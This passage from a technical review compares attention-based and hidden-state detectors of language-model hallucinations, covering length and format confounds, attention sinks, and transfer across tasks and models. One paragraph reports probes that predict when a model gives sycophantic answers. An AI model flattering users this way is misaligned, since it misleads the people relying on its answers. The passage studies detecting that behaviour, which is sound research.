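| Even over 100 tokens | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Measured by the norm, a head that divides its attention between two tokens is the easiest to change, and a head that spreads it over a hundred is nearly as fixed as a sharp one. The later version uses the trace, for which the formula is exact. The algebra doesn't show whether the trace is the right measure of instability.

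The Jacobian is also only half of the calculation. The gradient that reaches score i is

p_i(g_i − Σ p_k g_k),

where g_i is how much the training error would change if weight i changed. Suppose the error depends only on the first weight, with g_1 = 1. Then the first score's gradient is 0.19 in the even four-token head and 0.03 in the sharp one. If the error depended ten times as strongly on the sharp head's weight, the sharp head would receive the larger gradient, 0.29. And if all four tokens in the even head are equally useful, every g_i is the same and the gradient is zero. That head will stay diffuse however long training lasts, because diffuse attention is what works. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the gradient that actually reaches each head.

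#### The test on OLMo

Ostmeier and colleagues tested one prediction by running 1,000 TriviaQA examples through five versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, saved at different points in training. On examples that the model learned, the spread of attention fell by 0.0035 relative to a control (p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹²).

The comparison with a control is valuable because attention might sharpen on all text as training goes on. The February version only tracked head entropies during training, which can't show whether a model learned a particular fact or just improved generally. Given its p-value, the new result is unlikely to be due to chance.

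The effect is tiny, however. In the four-token example above, raising a head's largest weight from 0.970 to 0.972 changes both the trace and the entropy by about 0.004. If the 0.0035 is an average over all heads, a few of them may have changed much more. Otherwise, it is hard to see how a shift this small could produce AUROCs of 0.8 on other models. It is also unclear why the spread is lower on learned examples. Learning a fact may sharpen attention, or the model may attend more sharply whenever the text it is about to write is easy for it to predict.

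Diffuse attention can be the right behaviour for a head. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, the heads that recognise the possible labels are among the most important, and they gather information broadly from the examples in the prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes "diffuse" as an ordinary role category.

Sharp attention does not necessarily mean that the model has learned anything relevant. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) compares important heads with randomly chosen ones and finds that the random ones put much of their attention on the first token, which often means the head does nothing. Such a head has very low entropy. If it starts to do useful work on a hard question, its attention moves to other tokens and its entropy may rise, even though the model is now using more of the relevant information. This may be one reason high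 entropy predicts correct answers in some heads.

Even if this account is correct, it applies only to features that measure how widely attention is spread. It can't explain any lead that lookback ratios or AggTruth's passage sums have over hidden-state probes, because those features measure where attention goes. It also fits recall better than reading. A model may answer correctly from a supplied document even if it never saw the facts in training, because it only needs to have learned how to find an answer in a text.

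### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The four accounts make different predictions, and one set of answers from one language model could test most of them. Researchers should collect the answers from several quite different tasks, leave each task out of training in turn, and choose the layer and the penalty strength using only the training tasks.

To test whether attention features transfer better because they carry less information about topic, one could first train a classifier to name the dataset from head entropies alone. Dubanowska and colleagues found that hidden states identify one type of prompt perfectly. If entropies do nearly as well, they also retain information about the task. The next step would be to use the method in *LEACE* to remove from both kinds of input everything that a linear classifier could use to name the dataset, and then retrain the error detectors.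 If the hidden-state probe transfers poorly because it relies on topic, it should improve on the unseen task, and the attention classifier should hardly change. Each dataset would need the same share of wrong answers, since otherwise removing the dataset's identity would also remove part of the error signal.

A related check needs no retraining. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) predicts a probe's score from the problem's source, its difficulty, the length of the reasoning and the form of the answer, subtracts that prediction from the actual score, and computes the AUROC of what is left. Doing the same for both detectors would show how much each relies on recognising the kind of question.

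To test whether size explains the difference, researchers could compress hidden states and head entropies to 8, 32, 128 and 512 components, without using labels, and compare them at each size on the unseen task. If the number of inputs explains it, the two should score about the same at equal size. If head entropy still scores higher at 32 components, size is not the explanation. None of the size-matched comparisons above compares attention weights with hidden states on a new task, so this is probably the informative experiment that would take the least work.

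Researchers could test the effect of sign reversals by fitting the same logistic regression to head entropies twice, once as usual and once requiring that higher entropy only raise the predicted risk. The constrained version can still learn which heads matter, but not a reversed sign. If reversals cause most of the performance loss on new tasks, this version should do worse than the usual one on familiar data and better on new tasks. It should also beat the untrained average, because it can ignore unhelpful heads. For hidden states, the corresponding test would use a score with no learned direction, such as the vector's length, with its sign set once for each model.

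The OLMo result compares examples the model happened to learn in training with examples it didn't, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. A stronger test would be to invent several hundred facts, continue training a model such as OLMo on a random half of them while recording the gradient at every head, and then ask the model about all of them. If Ostmeier and colleagues are right, attention will sharpen mainly on the facts in the trained half, and mainly in heads that received large gradients. Those heads should then predict errors on an unrelated task better than the same number of random heads. If they don't, training may still sharpen attention, but that would not be why head entropy transfers.

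## Could attention features be measuring length or format instead of error?

Attention features change with an answer's length and format, and wrong answers are often longer than right ones or formatted differently. A detector that measures little more than length could therefore score well, and even transfer to other datasets where wrong answers tend to be longer. The explanations so far assume instead that attention features respond to something about the error.

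### How length changes the features

If a head spreads its attention evenly over T tokens, the Jacobian trace that Ostmeier and colleagues use to measure spread is 1 − 1/T, which is 0.90 for 10 tokens, 0.99 for 100 and 0.999 for 1,000. The head spreads its attention evenly in each case, but a longer text gives it a higher score and so a higher predicted risk. The trace levels off quickly, while the entropy H2 keeps growing, from 2.3 to 4.6 to 6.9 over the same lengths.

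*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev et al., 2026) corrects for text length by dividing a row's Shannon entropy by log n, where n is the number of tokens the head can attend to. Attention spread evenly over all n tokens then scores 1 at any length, but no single correction suits every head. A head that always divides its weight equally among four tokens has the same uncorrected entropy in any text, but its corrected score is 0.30 in a 100-token text and 0.20 in a 1,000-token one.

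The lookback ratio uses averages per token, which removes the effect of length only if the head spreads its attention evenly. Suppose a head always puts 0.9 of its weight on the context and 0.1 on the generated text. With 100 context tokens and ten generated tokens, the averages are 0.009 and 0.01, so the ratio is 0.47. With 1,000 context tokens, the first average drops to 0.0009 and the ratio to 0.08, though the head divides its attention exactly as before. A longer answer raises the ratio, which is 0.90 with 100 context tokens and 100 generated ones. A detector trained on short articles could therefore fail on long ones because the ratio changes with length, not because of any change in errors.

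### Weight parked on the first token

Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is the most common attention sink. *KVSmooth* (2026) credits the discovery to the earlier StreamingLLM work and cites a geometric explanation. The first token's key lies at a small angle to most queries, so its dot product with them tends to be large whatever the text.

When a sink takes most of a head's weight, it can dominate head entropy, so the trace mostly measures the sink's share. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token and spreads the other 0.1 over 100 tokens, its trace is 0.19. If it puts that 0.1 on a single word instead, the trace is 0.18, so the part of the attention that might matter barely affects it. But if the sink's share falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the rest stays spread out, the trace rises to 0.36.

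The lookback ratio has a different problem, which is that it counts the first token as part of the prompt. A head with 0.9 of its weight on that token gets the same ratio as a head with 0.9 on the relevant passage. Binkowski and colleagues argue that heavy attention to sinks in the prompt is not reliable evidence of grounding and does not consistently go with a lower risk of hallucination. They link hallucination more closely to sinks among the generated tokens. AggTruth should be less affected by the first token because it counts only the weight on the passage.

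### Wrong answers are often longer

The clearest case of length standing in for error is HaluEval's question-answering set, for which ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers on request. The prompt in *HaluEval* (2023) allowed a hallucinated answer "about 5 more words" than the right one, which is a lot when the right answer is a name. *Chainpoll* (2023) found that the hallucinated answers averaged 66 characters and the clean ones 14. About 90% of the clean answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the hallucinated ones. Flagging every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore catch 95% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag 10% of the clean answers, for an AUROC of 0.925. *Chainpoll* warns that success based on length would not transfer to natural errors.

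Hallucinated and faithful answers also differ in length in PHANTOM, a set of questions about financial filings, though HaluEval is the more extreme case. PHANTOM's hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and its faithful ones 35.0, according to *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026). Whether an answer contains a digit is much less informative, since about 71% of the hallucinated answers do, compared with 67% of the faithful ones.

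The gap narrows but doesn't disappear when models write their own answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used answer length as a detector on three question sets, with GPT-4o-mini judging correctness. The table combines its results with Volodichev and colleagues' results for HaluEval, RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, and with van Dijk's check on Llama-3.2-3B.

| Answers | AUROC of length alone |
|---|---|
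| HaluEval questions | 0.97 |
| RAGTruth questions | 0.70 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.57 |
| Three question sets, Mistral-7B | 0.66–0.73 |
| Three question sets, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64–0.69 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 |

(The last figure is 0.36 in van Dijk's table, which scores length as a predictor of correct answers.) On TriviaQA, van Dijk's attention classifier reached at least 0.835 with the same model, so length could explain only part of its success. On RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues found that longer responses contain hallucinations much more often, but they found no consistent relationship between length and their uncertainty scores.

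The correctness labels can also depend on length. ROUGE-L, a common way to mark answers, measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference. In *The Illusion of Progress*, repeating Mistral's sentences four times raised the measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964. Repetition adds no false statements, but it lowers the overlap with a short reference, so ROUGE-L can mark a correct answer wrong because it is long.

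Exact matching can also make error labels depend on format. Ostmeier and colleagues asked for HotpotQA answers of one to five words, but Llama-3.1-8B's answer sections averaged 48 tokens, compared with 8 for Qwen3-8B. Some of the Llama answers marked as errors may therefore be correct but in the wrong format. A classifier trained on these labels could learn to recognise format instead of error, and its scores of 0.86 to 0.88 on HotpotQA don't rule this out.

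### Attention to evidence, or a full stop?

Length matters most for a result by Aizierjiang Aiersilan in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. Aiersilan gave three models 400 ready-made answers from each of four datasets and measured the Shannon entropy of attention at the last token of each answer, averaged over all the heads in a layer. On HaluEval, first-layer entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.941 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.902 for Mistral-7B and 0.866 for Qwen2.5-7B. On the other three datasets, the best of the three layers tested had AUROCs of only 0.489 to 0.774.

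HaluEval is the only one of the four datasets that places a passage before the question. Aiersilan's explanation is that when the passage supports the answer, attention concentrates on the relevant words and its entropy falls, but attention stays diffuse when the passage doesn't support the answer.

However, the length rule from *Chainpoll* does about as well without access to the passage. Aiersilan did not control for length, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

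The direct effect of extra tokens is probably too small to explain it. If the passage and question take up 100 tokens, going from a 4-token answer to a 15-token one raises the entropy of evenly spread attention by only 0.10. Format is a more plausible explanation. Volodichev and colleagues describe HaluEval's faithful answers as mostly short names and its hallucinated ones as long sentences. Unlike a name, a long sentence usually ends in a full stop. A first-layer head computes its query from the current token alone, so every full stop produces the same query apart from the effect of its position. First-layer entropy might therefore separate full stops from names.

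A first-layer signal is also unlikely to reflect an assessment of evidence, since the model has done almost no processing by then. Aiersilan's explanation could still hold in a limited form, because a first-layer head can match identical words. The last word of a copied name, for example, could attend to the same word in the passage. Rerunning the test on answers of equal length with the final punctuation removed would show how much of the signal remains.

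### Hidden-state probes can use length too

Hidden-state probes could also be measuring length or format, because hidden states contain information about both. A probe on the last token can learn whether that token is a full stop. Some probes use the standard deviation of the hidden states over an answer, which is 0 for a one-token answer.

On HaluEval, Aiersilan's probes scored 0.997 to 0.998, only slightly above the 0.970 achieved by word count alone. *Grounding Probes* reports scores of 0.837 to 0.943 for probes transferred to the same question set. These scores are lower than the word-count score, though on their own they would suggest successful transfer. The comparison is rough because the samples differ somewhat.

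Hidden-state detectors that don't use labels can be just as sensitive to answer length. EigenScore samples several answers and measures how much their hidden states vary. In *The Illusion of Progress*, EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

Other results, including Lee and colleagues' comparison with length, show that probes measure more than length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides its test answers into four groups by length. A detector built on a model's latent signals had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group. Its AUROC fell to 0.865 on the longest tenth of answers, but there were only 31 of them.

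Aiersilan's synthetic dataset is another possible control for length and format, because its true and false statements differ by a single word. Probes scored at least 0.998 on it, but they may have been tested on statements they had trained on, since the 400 items come from only 78 facts and many must be repeats.

### What is left after matching for length

Volodichev and colleagues provide the best control. They used HaluBench, a collection of answers from six sources, including HaluEval. They kept equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated HaluEval answers at each word count, which left 1,108 of 10,000. Length alone then scored 0.500 on HaluEval and 0.586 on all of HaluBench, where shorter answers were now slightly more likely to be hallucinated.

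Volodichev and colleagues ran the answers through four frozen Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained separate logistic regressions on several kinds of input. One used sink scores from every head and another used hidden states from one middle layer, each compressed to 64 numbers. A third used seven simple attention features, including entropy, the largest weight and the share of attention on the first token.

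| Inputs | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven attention features | 0.627 | 0.636 | 0.652 | 0.660 |
| Sink scores | 0.801 | 0.821 | 0.871 | 0.877 |
| Hidden states | 0.792 | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Sink scores and hidden states | 0.814 | 0.846 | 0.877 | 0.881 |

Both sink scores and hidden states remain good predictors of error, so neither family measures only length. With the same number of inputs, sink scores predict error slightly better than hidden states on three of the four models.

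The seven simple features are far weaker. A classifier given only the words of the answer scored 0.663, at least as high as all four. On RAGTruth's questions, where Volodichev and colleagues did not match lengths, the same seven features scored 0.838 to 0.856. Length probably helps them there, although length alone scores only about 0.70.

This result is a warning about entropy, but it is not a fair test of head entropy as Ostmeier and colleagues use it, because the seven features on HaluBench came from a single head, while a head-entropy classifier uses a separate value from every head. Volodichev and colleagues also did not balance lengths in the other five sources, so the matching was incomplete.

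#### Length-matched answers can still differ in copying

A second experiment on the same data partly supports Aiersilan's view that attention responds to evidence. It uses induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Volodichev and colleagues measured how much attention these heads gave to their strongest sink while the 8B model read each answer. On the length-matched HaluEval answers, this measure alone had an AUROC of 0.93 when they chose the number of heads using HaluEval, and 0.78 to 0.91 when they chose it using another source.

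Attention can therefore separate supported from unsupported answers of equal length. This is likely because an induction head can match a copied answer to the passage, whereas with an invented answer its weight stays on the attention sink. If so, the score measures copying, which usually but not always accompanies support. A correct paraphrase or a correct sum would then score like an unsupported answer.

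The results on DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage, fit this account. INTRYGUE combines sink weights with the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities. It reached 0.92 on HaluEval but only 0.38 to 0.41 on DROP, which means it ranked right answers as riskier than wrong ones more often than not. No attention score exceeded 0.53 on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial reports.

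The lookback ratio transferred worst. Volodichev and colleagues chose up to ten heads on one source, averaged their ratios, and tested the mean on the other five sources. Its AUROC fell by 0.15 on average, to 0.51. On RAGTruth, the AUROC was 0.88 with heads chosen on RAGTruth itself and 0.31 with heads chosen on CovidQA, a set of questions about the pandemic. The average fall in AUROC was 0.05 for LLM-Check's score and 0.04 for the sink score.

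These results weaken the claim that lookback ratios predict error on new tasks. They don't show that hidden states would have done better, because the transfer test included no hidden-state probe. The original Lookback Lens trains a classifier on all the heads, which might transfer better than an average of ten heads. Each source had only 138 to 166 test answers, so a typical score is uncertain by about 0.09 either way.

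### Long reasoning before a wrong answer

Length might explain why head entropy predicts error better on some models than on others. The untrained average scored 0.80 to 0.82 on the three Qwen3 models and 0.536 on Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen3 models reason at length before they answer, typically for 200 to 500 tokens, and Llama does not. Ostmeier and colleagues leave the difference as an open question. Gemma-4-12B also reasons first but scored 0.733, so reasoning doesn't guarantee a score as high as Qwen3's.

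Head entropy also scored higher on the dataset where models wrote more before answering. On MedMCQA, the models that reason wrote 368 to 519 tokens on average before answering, and head entropy scored 0.806. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, they wrote 154 to 316 tokens, and head entropy scored 0.693 and 0.668.

The models may reason for longer before wrong answers, as a person might on a hard question. Because longer text tends to raise the trace, head entropy would then rank those answers as riskier without measuring anything about what the model had learned. This remains a hypothesis, because Ostmeier and colleagues do not report separate lengths for right and wrong answers, or a test on answers of equal length.

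The experimental set-up gives a specific reason to suspect that attention features are measuring length. The experiments limited responses to 768 tokens and removed cut-off responses from the training data only. A response that reaches the limit while still reasoning has no final answer, so exact matching would mark it wrong, and it would also be among the longest in the test set. This may have happened often on MedMCQA, where Qwen3-8B averaged 505 tokens of reasoning and got only 39% of the questions right, while Llama-3.1-8B, an older model that answers directly, got 50%.

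#### The reversal on MATH

The same hypothesis could explain the results on MATH, where three untrained scores behave unusually:

- Head entropy reaches 0.879, its highest score on any dataset.
- LLM-Check's attention score reaches 0.882, compared with 0.721 or less on the other four datasets.
- The average lookback ratio falls to 0.376, its only result below 0.5, so a high ratio more often goes with a wrong answer.

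Longer wrong answers could produce all of these results. If attention is even, each token's weight on itself is 1/T, so LLM-Check's confidence score falls as the text grows, while the trace rises. If a head instead keeps fixed shares of its weight on the prompt and on the generated text, its lookback ratio rises with the length of the generated text. The first two scores would then mark long wrong answers as risky, while the lookback ratio would mark them as safe.

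Length has only a small effect on the trace, which weakens the case that the trace is measuring length. With even attention, going from 300 to 700 tokens raises the trace by only 0.002. AUROC depends only on how the examples are ranked, so a small shift can matter, but only if the average trace doesn't vary much for other reasons.

The lookback ratio may also reverse on MATH for a reason other than length. In a maths problem, the final answer comes from the working, so attending closely to its own working may help a model answer correctly. The ratio would then reverse even if right and wrong answers were equally long. This wouldn't explain why the other two scores rise.

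#### Sampling at a higher temperature

Format is a less likely explanation for head entropy's failure on randomly sampled MedMCQA answers (temperature 1). The classifiers were trained on answers sampled with almost no randomness. On the temperature 1 answers, their AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.24, and the models' accuracy dropped below chance.

If most of those extra errors were failures to follow the required format, a classifier that detects format should have done well, because every answer marked correct must have followed it. Head entropy did poorly, which suggests that it doesn't detect format failures in general, though it may still detect the kinds that were common in its training data.

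Ostmeier and colleagues could test the length hypothesis on the thousands of test responses they already have for each dataset. They could drop the responses that hit the 768-token limit, pair each remaining wrong answer with a right answer of similar reasoning length from the same dataset and model, and recompute the AUROC within those pairs. They should also report the AUROC of the number of generated tokens alone as a baseline. If the AUROC within pairs stays near 0.88 on MATH, length is not the explanation. If it falls towards 0.5 and the token count alone comes close to 0.88, head entropy is mostly measuring length on that dataset.

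## Do the same features work on a different language model?

Features are harder to transfer to a different language model than to a different task, because the coordinates of a hidden state and the numbering of attention heads are arbitrary in each model.

The probe in the earlier example reads coordinate x and has an AUROC of 0.92, while coordinate y is noise. Rotating all the hidden states by 90 degrees and adjusting the model's matrices to match would leave the model's text unchanged but move the error signal to y. The old probe would then read only noise, and its AUROC would be 0.5. A rotation of 180 degrees would flip the sign of x, so its AUROC would be 0.08.

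### From a 7B model to a 13B model

In an early attempt, Chuang and colleagues moved Lookback Lens from Llama-2-7B-Chat to the 13B version. They ran both models on the same answers, written by the 7B model, and fitted a linear regression to predict the 7B model's lookback ratios from the 13B model's. The 7B classifier could then use the predicted ratios without retraining. The table compares its AUROC on the 13B model with that of a classifier trained on the 13B model.

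| Trained on | Tested on | Spans, 13B classifier | Spans, 7B classifier | Windows, 13B classifier | Windows, 7B classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.604 | 0.588 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.608 | 0.605 |
| Questions | Other questions | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.637 | 0.624 |

On marked spans, the classifier transferred from another model scored 0.06 to 0.13 lower than the 13B model's own classifier. The gap was largest when the task stayed the same, although Chuang and colleagues say the two classifiers were closer in that case. On eight-token windows the gap was less than 0.02, but even the 13B model's own classifier was weak there.

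The 7B classifier also improved the 13B model's output, raising the share of fully supported XSum summaries by 3.2 points, from 52.9%. The gain on the 7B model was 9.6 points. However, the two models are closely related, and the experiment didn't include a hidden-state probe.

### Why head numbers carry no meaning

*LEMON* illustrates the problem by comparing Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. Describing a restaurant in Santa Barbara from a structured record, both models wrongly wrote that it opens from Monday to Sunday, though the record shows it closed on Mondays. At the word "Sunday", the lookback ratios of heads with the same layer and head number had a correlation of 0.04 between the two models. Head 13 in layer 30 had a ratio near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral. Over 104 hallucinated words that the two models shared, the correlation averaged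 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

The numbering of the heads is arbitrary because a layer adds up their outputs, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. If a layer has two heads, swapping them along with all their matrices would not change the text the model writes. But a classifier that relies on the numbering would give a different score. Suppose it gives head 1's ratio a weight of 3 and head 2's a weight of −1. With ratios of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 2.2 and the predicted risk is 0.90. After the swap, the total is −0.2 and the predicted risk is 0.45.

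Swapping layers, by contrast, would change the model, because each layer works on the output of the one before. But a layer's number is still of little use for comparing models of different depths. For example, layer 24 is near the end of a 28-layer model but just past the middle of a 40-layer one.

### A network that ignores head order

LEMON, the detector that the paper introduces, applies the same small neural network to every head and averages the results. In simplified form,

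score = ρ((1/n) Σ φ(x_h)),

where x_h describes head h, n is the number of heads, and φ and ρ are learned functions. Swapping two heads only changes the order of the sum. This can still capture more than a plain average of the raw values. If φ squares its input, ratios of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.34 in either order, while two ratios of 0.5 give 0.25, although both pairs average 0.5. The drawback is that LEMON can't learn that a particular numbered head is a good predictor. It has to recognise useful heads by their behaviour.

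In the full system, x_h comes from a graph whose points are windows of eight answer tokens, plus one point for the whole prompt. Attention weights above 0.1 form the links. For each head, the network passes information along the links from earlier windows to later ones. LEMON also uses the probability that the model gave each token, so it is not a pure attention feature.

The idea of learning on such a graph comes from *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025), which introduces CHARM, a detector built for use within one model. CHARM receives the weights of all heads in a fixed order. Frasca and colleagues prove that it can approximate both lookback ratios and the LLM-Check score as closely as desired, so it should be able to learn either one if useful.

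### Results on held-out models

The LEMON paper trained each detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, using all three RAGTruth tasks. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the tasks. The token-probability score needs no training.

| Held-out model | Token probability | Lookback | Lookback, heads aligned | Hidden states | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.578 | 0.488 | 0.613 | 0.529 | 0.749 |
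| Llama-2-13B | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.525 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.676 | 0.495 | 0.575 | 0.510 | 0.685 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.503 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.616 | 0.543 | 0.501 | 0.493 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.611 | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.522 | 0.663 |
| **Average** | 0.598 | 0.515 | 0.571 | 0.514 | 0.694 |

Plain lookback ratios did little better than guessing, and CHARM did slightly worse, at 0.481. Replacing LEMON's order-ignoring layers with ordinary ones lowered its average from 0.694 to 0.587. This is good evidence that ignoring order helps, because the inputs and training data stayed the same.

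The hidden-state result is almost no evidence about whether hidden states can transfer. The developers took layer 24 of each model, added zeros to the shorter vectors until all had 5,120 coordinates, and compressed each vector to 128 numbers. They didn't align the coordinates, so coordinate 17 of a Llama model shared a column with coordinate 17 of a Qwen model. One would expect a score near 0.5 from this setup.

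The aligned version of lookback also used a fairly weak alignment. It matches layers by relative depth, then pairs heads with similar average ratios, estimating the new model's averages from a single answer. Chuang and colleagues used a regression based on many texts processed by both models, so alignment can probably do better than 0.571.

LEMON's lead over token probability is also uneven, at 0.17 and 0.23 on the two Llama-2 models but between 0.01 and 0.07 on the other four. Noisy labels could explain some of this difference. Qwen2.5-32B labelled the answers of Mistral-Nemo and the two Qwen models, and a manual check found that it often flagged supported content. But LEMON's lead is smallest on Mistral-7B, which has human labels.

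Token probabilities account for much of LEMON's success. Without them, LEMON scored 0.656. A trained network given only token probabilities scored 0.645, compared with 0.598 for the untrained score. Adding attention to token probabilities therefore improves a trained network's score by about 0.05, which is about half of LEMON's 0.10 lead over the untrained score.

Training LEMON does not seem to require many models. When trained on one model and tested on the other five, it still averaged 0.669. Its advantage largely disappears once labels from the new model are available. With ten labelled answers, a classifier fitted to LEMON's internal features beat one fitted to lookback ratios by 0.022, but with more labelled answers the two performed about equally well.

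#### New models and new datasets together

The most demanding test changed the model, the dataset and the task at once. It applied the trained detectors, unchanged, to Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA, two sets of questions that models answer from memory. The ten combinations of model and dataset included SmolLM2-135M, which has only nine attention heads per layer. LEMON averaged 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probability.

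That is only slightly below its 0.694 on RAGTruth, even though only RAGTruth's answers rely on a supplied text. This suggests that some of what LEMON measures is common to both kinds of error. But each combination has at most 100 answers, and the scores range from 0.551 on Phi-4-mini, where token probability did better, to 0.794 on SmolLM2-1.7B.

The LEMON paper does not test the trained probability-only network on these datasets, though it was the stronger baseline. It also does not report how well a window's position in the answer predicts error. Attention patterns change as an answer grows, so if errors are more common late in an answer, a detector could do fairly well by tracking position.

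### Aligning the hidden states

A hidden-state probe can work on a new model if that model's hidden states are first mapped onto the original model's. The usual method is to run models A and B on the same unlabelled sentences and fit h_A ≈ M h_B + b, where h_A and h_B are their hidden states. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that a probe's weight vector w from model A then becomes Mᵀw in model B, because w · (M h_B) = (Mᵀw) · h_B, and b only shifts every score by the same amount. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, found that such maps largely preserve a classifier's decisions across independently trained models.

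*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tested probe transfer on six models from four families, using 600 neutral sentences to fit a rotation that maps one model's hidden states to another's. The rotation preserves lengths and angles only within the space those sentences cover, at most 599 directions, so the map loses any part of a probe that lies outside it. On true and false statements from TruthfulQA, a transferred mean-shift probe had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.87 for one trained on the new model. Hidden-state probes can therefore work on a different model, at least when the label describes a text the model is given.

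The simplest methods transferred best. Mean-shift probes matched or beat logistic regression on all four main tasks, which also included maths problems and harmful requests. More flexible maps fitted the neutral sentences more closely than a rotation but transferred worse, typically scoring 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the rotation. Alpman and Altun found that these maps shrink directions that vary little in neutral text, and a probe may depend on those directions. This may partly explain why probes lost so much accuracy between models in *HalluWord*, which fits its map by ridge regression, but the tasks are too different to be sure.

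Transfer was much worse when the label depended on the model's own behaviour. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict when a model would give a sycophantic answer. On a different model, the score for logistic regression fell from 0.82 to 0.62, and the score for the mean shift fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of the drop occurred because the models gave sycophantic answers to different prompts, so a label that was right for one model was wrong for another. The same problem would affect any probe that predicts errors from the question alone, since models differ in which questions they answer correctly. The sycophancy test covers only 32 claims and four models.

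### Using another model as the reader

Any model can serve as an observer, a fixed model that reads another model's finished answer. A probe then scores the observer's hidden states. This method requires no alignment between models and works even when the answering model is available only through a text interface.

*Grounding Probes* tests probes on four observer models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, that read RAGTruth answers written by six other models. With the largest observer, AUROC averaged 0.857, ranging from 0.81 on GPT-4's answers to 0.92 on Llama-2-13B's. The training data also included answers from all six models. In further tests that left one of the six out of training, the average change in AUROC was close to zero. The paper estimates that using answers from an unseen model likely lowers AUROC by no more than about 0.02.

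Reading the observer's hidden states worked much better than asking it for a verdict. The same four models scored only 0.42 to 0.73 when asked whether an answer contained unsupported content, but this test used a single prompt with no tuning. Answer length explains little of the probe's success, since the probe's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when the comparison was limited to answers of similar length.

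These results come mainly from one benchmark, and the writers all date from 2023. Each probe works with only one observer. A text-only detector fine-tuned on the same dataset scored 0.864, which means that much of the signal can be detected without any model's hidden states.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the token where a hallucination starts. They measured PR-AUC, for which guessing gives 0.005 on their Mistral-7B answers. A probe on Mistral's own hidden states reached 0.221, while one on those of SmolLM2-1.7B, a much smaller model reading the same answers, reached 0.242. SmolLM2's lead is very uncertain, because the test set contains only 57 hallucination starts and each figure comes from one training run. With two simpler classifiers, Mistral's hidden states did better.

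When SmolLM2 processed its own answers, attention features scored 0.371 and hidden states 0.362. When Gemma-2-2B processed the same answers, hidden states scored higher, at 0.471 to 0.407. An attention advantage measured on a model's own answers may therefore not hold when a different model processes them.

An observer model's hidden states contain no record of how the writer model arrived at its answer. The probe can only detect a conflict between the answer and the supplied text, or between the answer and information the observer learned in training. That may be enough to catch contextual hallucinations, but the probe is likely to miss a wrong answer to a trivia question if the observer learned the same error.

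### A new writer or a new dataset?

With an observer model, the writer can change while the hidden-state coordinates the detector uses stay fixed. In *Grounding Probes*, testing on an unseen writer lowered the probe's score by at most about 0.02, while moving from RAGTruth's summaries to HaluEval's lowered it by 0.10 to 0.17. The observer stayed the same, so arbitrary coordinates can't explain why hidden-state probes lose accuracy on new datasets.

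Frasca and colleagues provide a useful check on whether attention features do better. They took the Llama-2-7B data from the original Lookback Lens experiments and split it so that no text appeared in both the training and test sets. They scored individual tokens, with these AUROCs:

| Detector | Questions to questions | Questions to summaries | Summaries to summaries | Summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
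| Lookback ratios | 0.719 | 0.686 | 0.744 | 0.620 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 0.730 | 0.634 | 0.713 | 0.638 |
| CHARM | 0.748 | 0.641 | 0.754 | 0.655 |

Lookback ratios lost 0.08 on average when the task changed, and hidden states lost 0.09. Neither did better in both directions of transfer. The probe's scores on the task it was trained on are also far below the 0.95 to 0.97 reported for windows in the original work. Scoring tokens instead of windows may account for some of the difference, but the difference still strengthens the suspicion that overlapping text inflated the earlier figures.

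Whether an input helps also depends on the kind of error. Adding hidden states to CHARM lowered its score on both of these datasets. On Mistral-7B's answers, which did not draw on a supplied document, adding them raised the score from 0.70 to 0.78 on a test of gender bias in pronoun resolution and from 0.77 to 0.81 on arithmetic.

LEMON suggests an experiment on task transfer. If the most useful heads differ between tasks, a network that ignores head numbers might transfer better than a classifier with a separate weight for each head, even within one model. Training both on RAGTruth's summaries and testing them on arithmetic answers from the same model would show whether it does.

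### The cost of reading attention

Fast attention code computes the attention weights in small blocks and never stores the full table, so a detector that needs the weights usually has to use slower code. In a test on a single example with Llama-2-13B, LEMON added 2.6 milliseconds, or 6%, to the time per generated token. LEMON's own network took 0.3 milliseconds of that, and extracting the weights and updating the graph took the rest.

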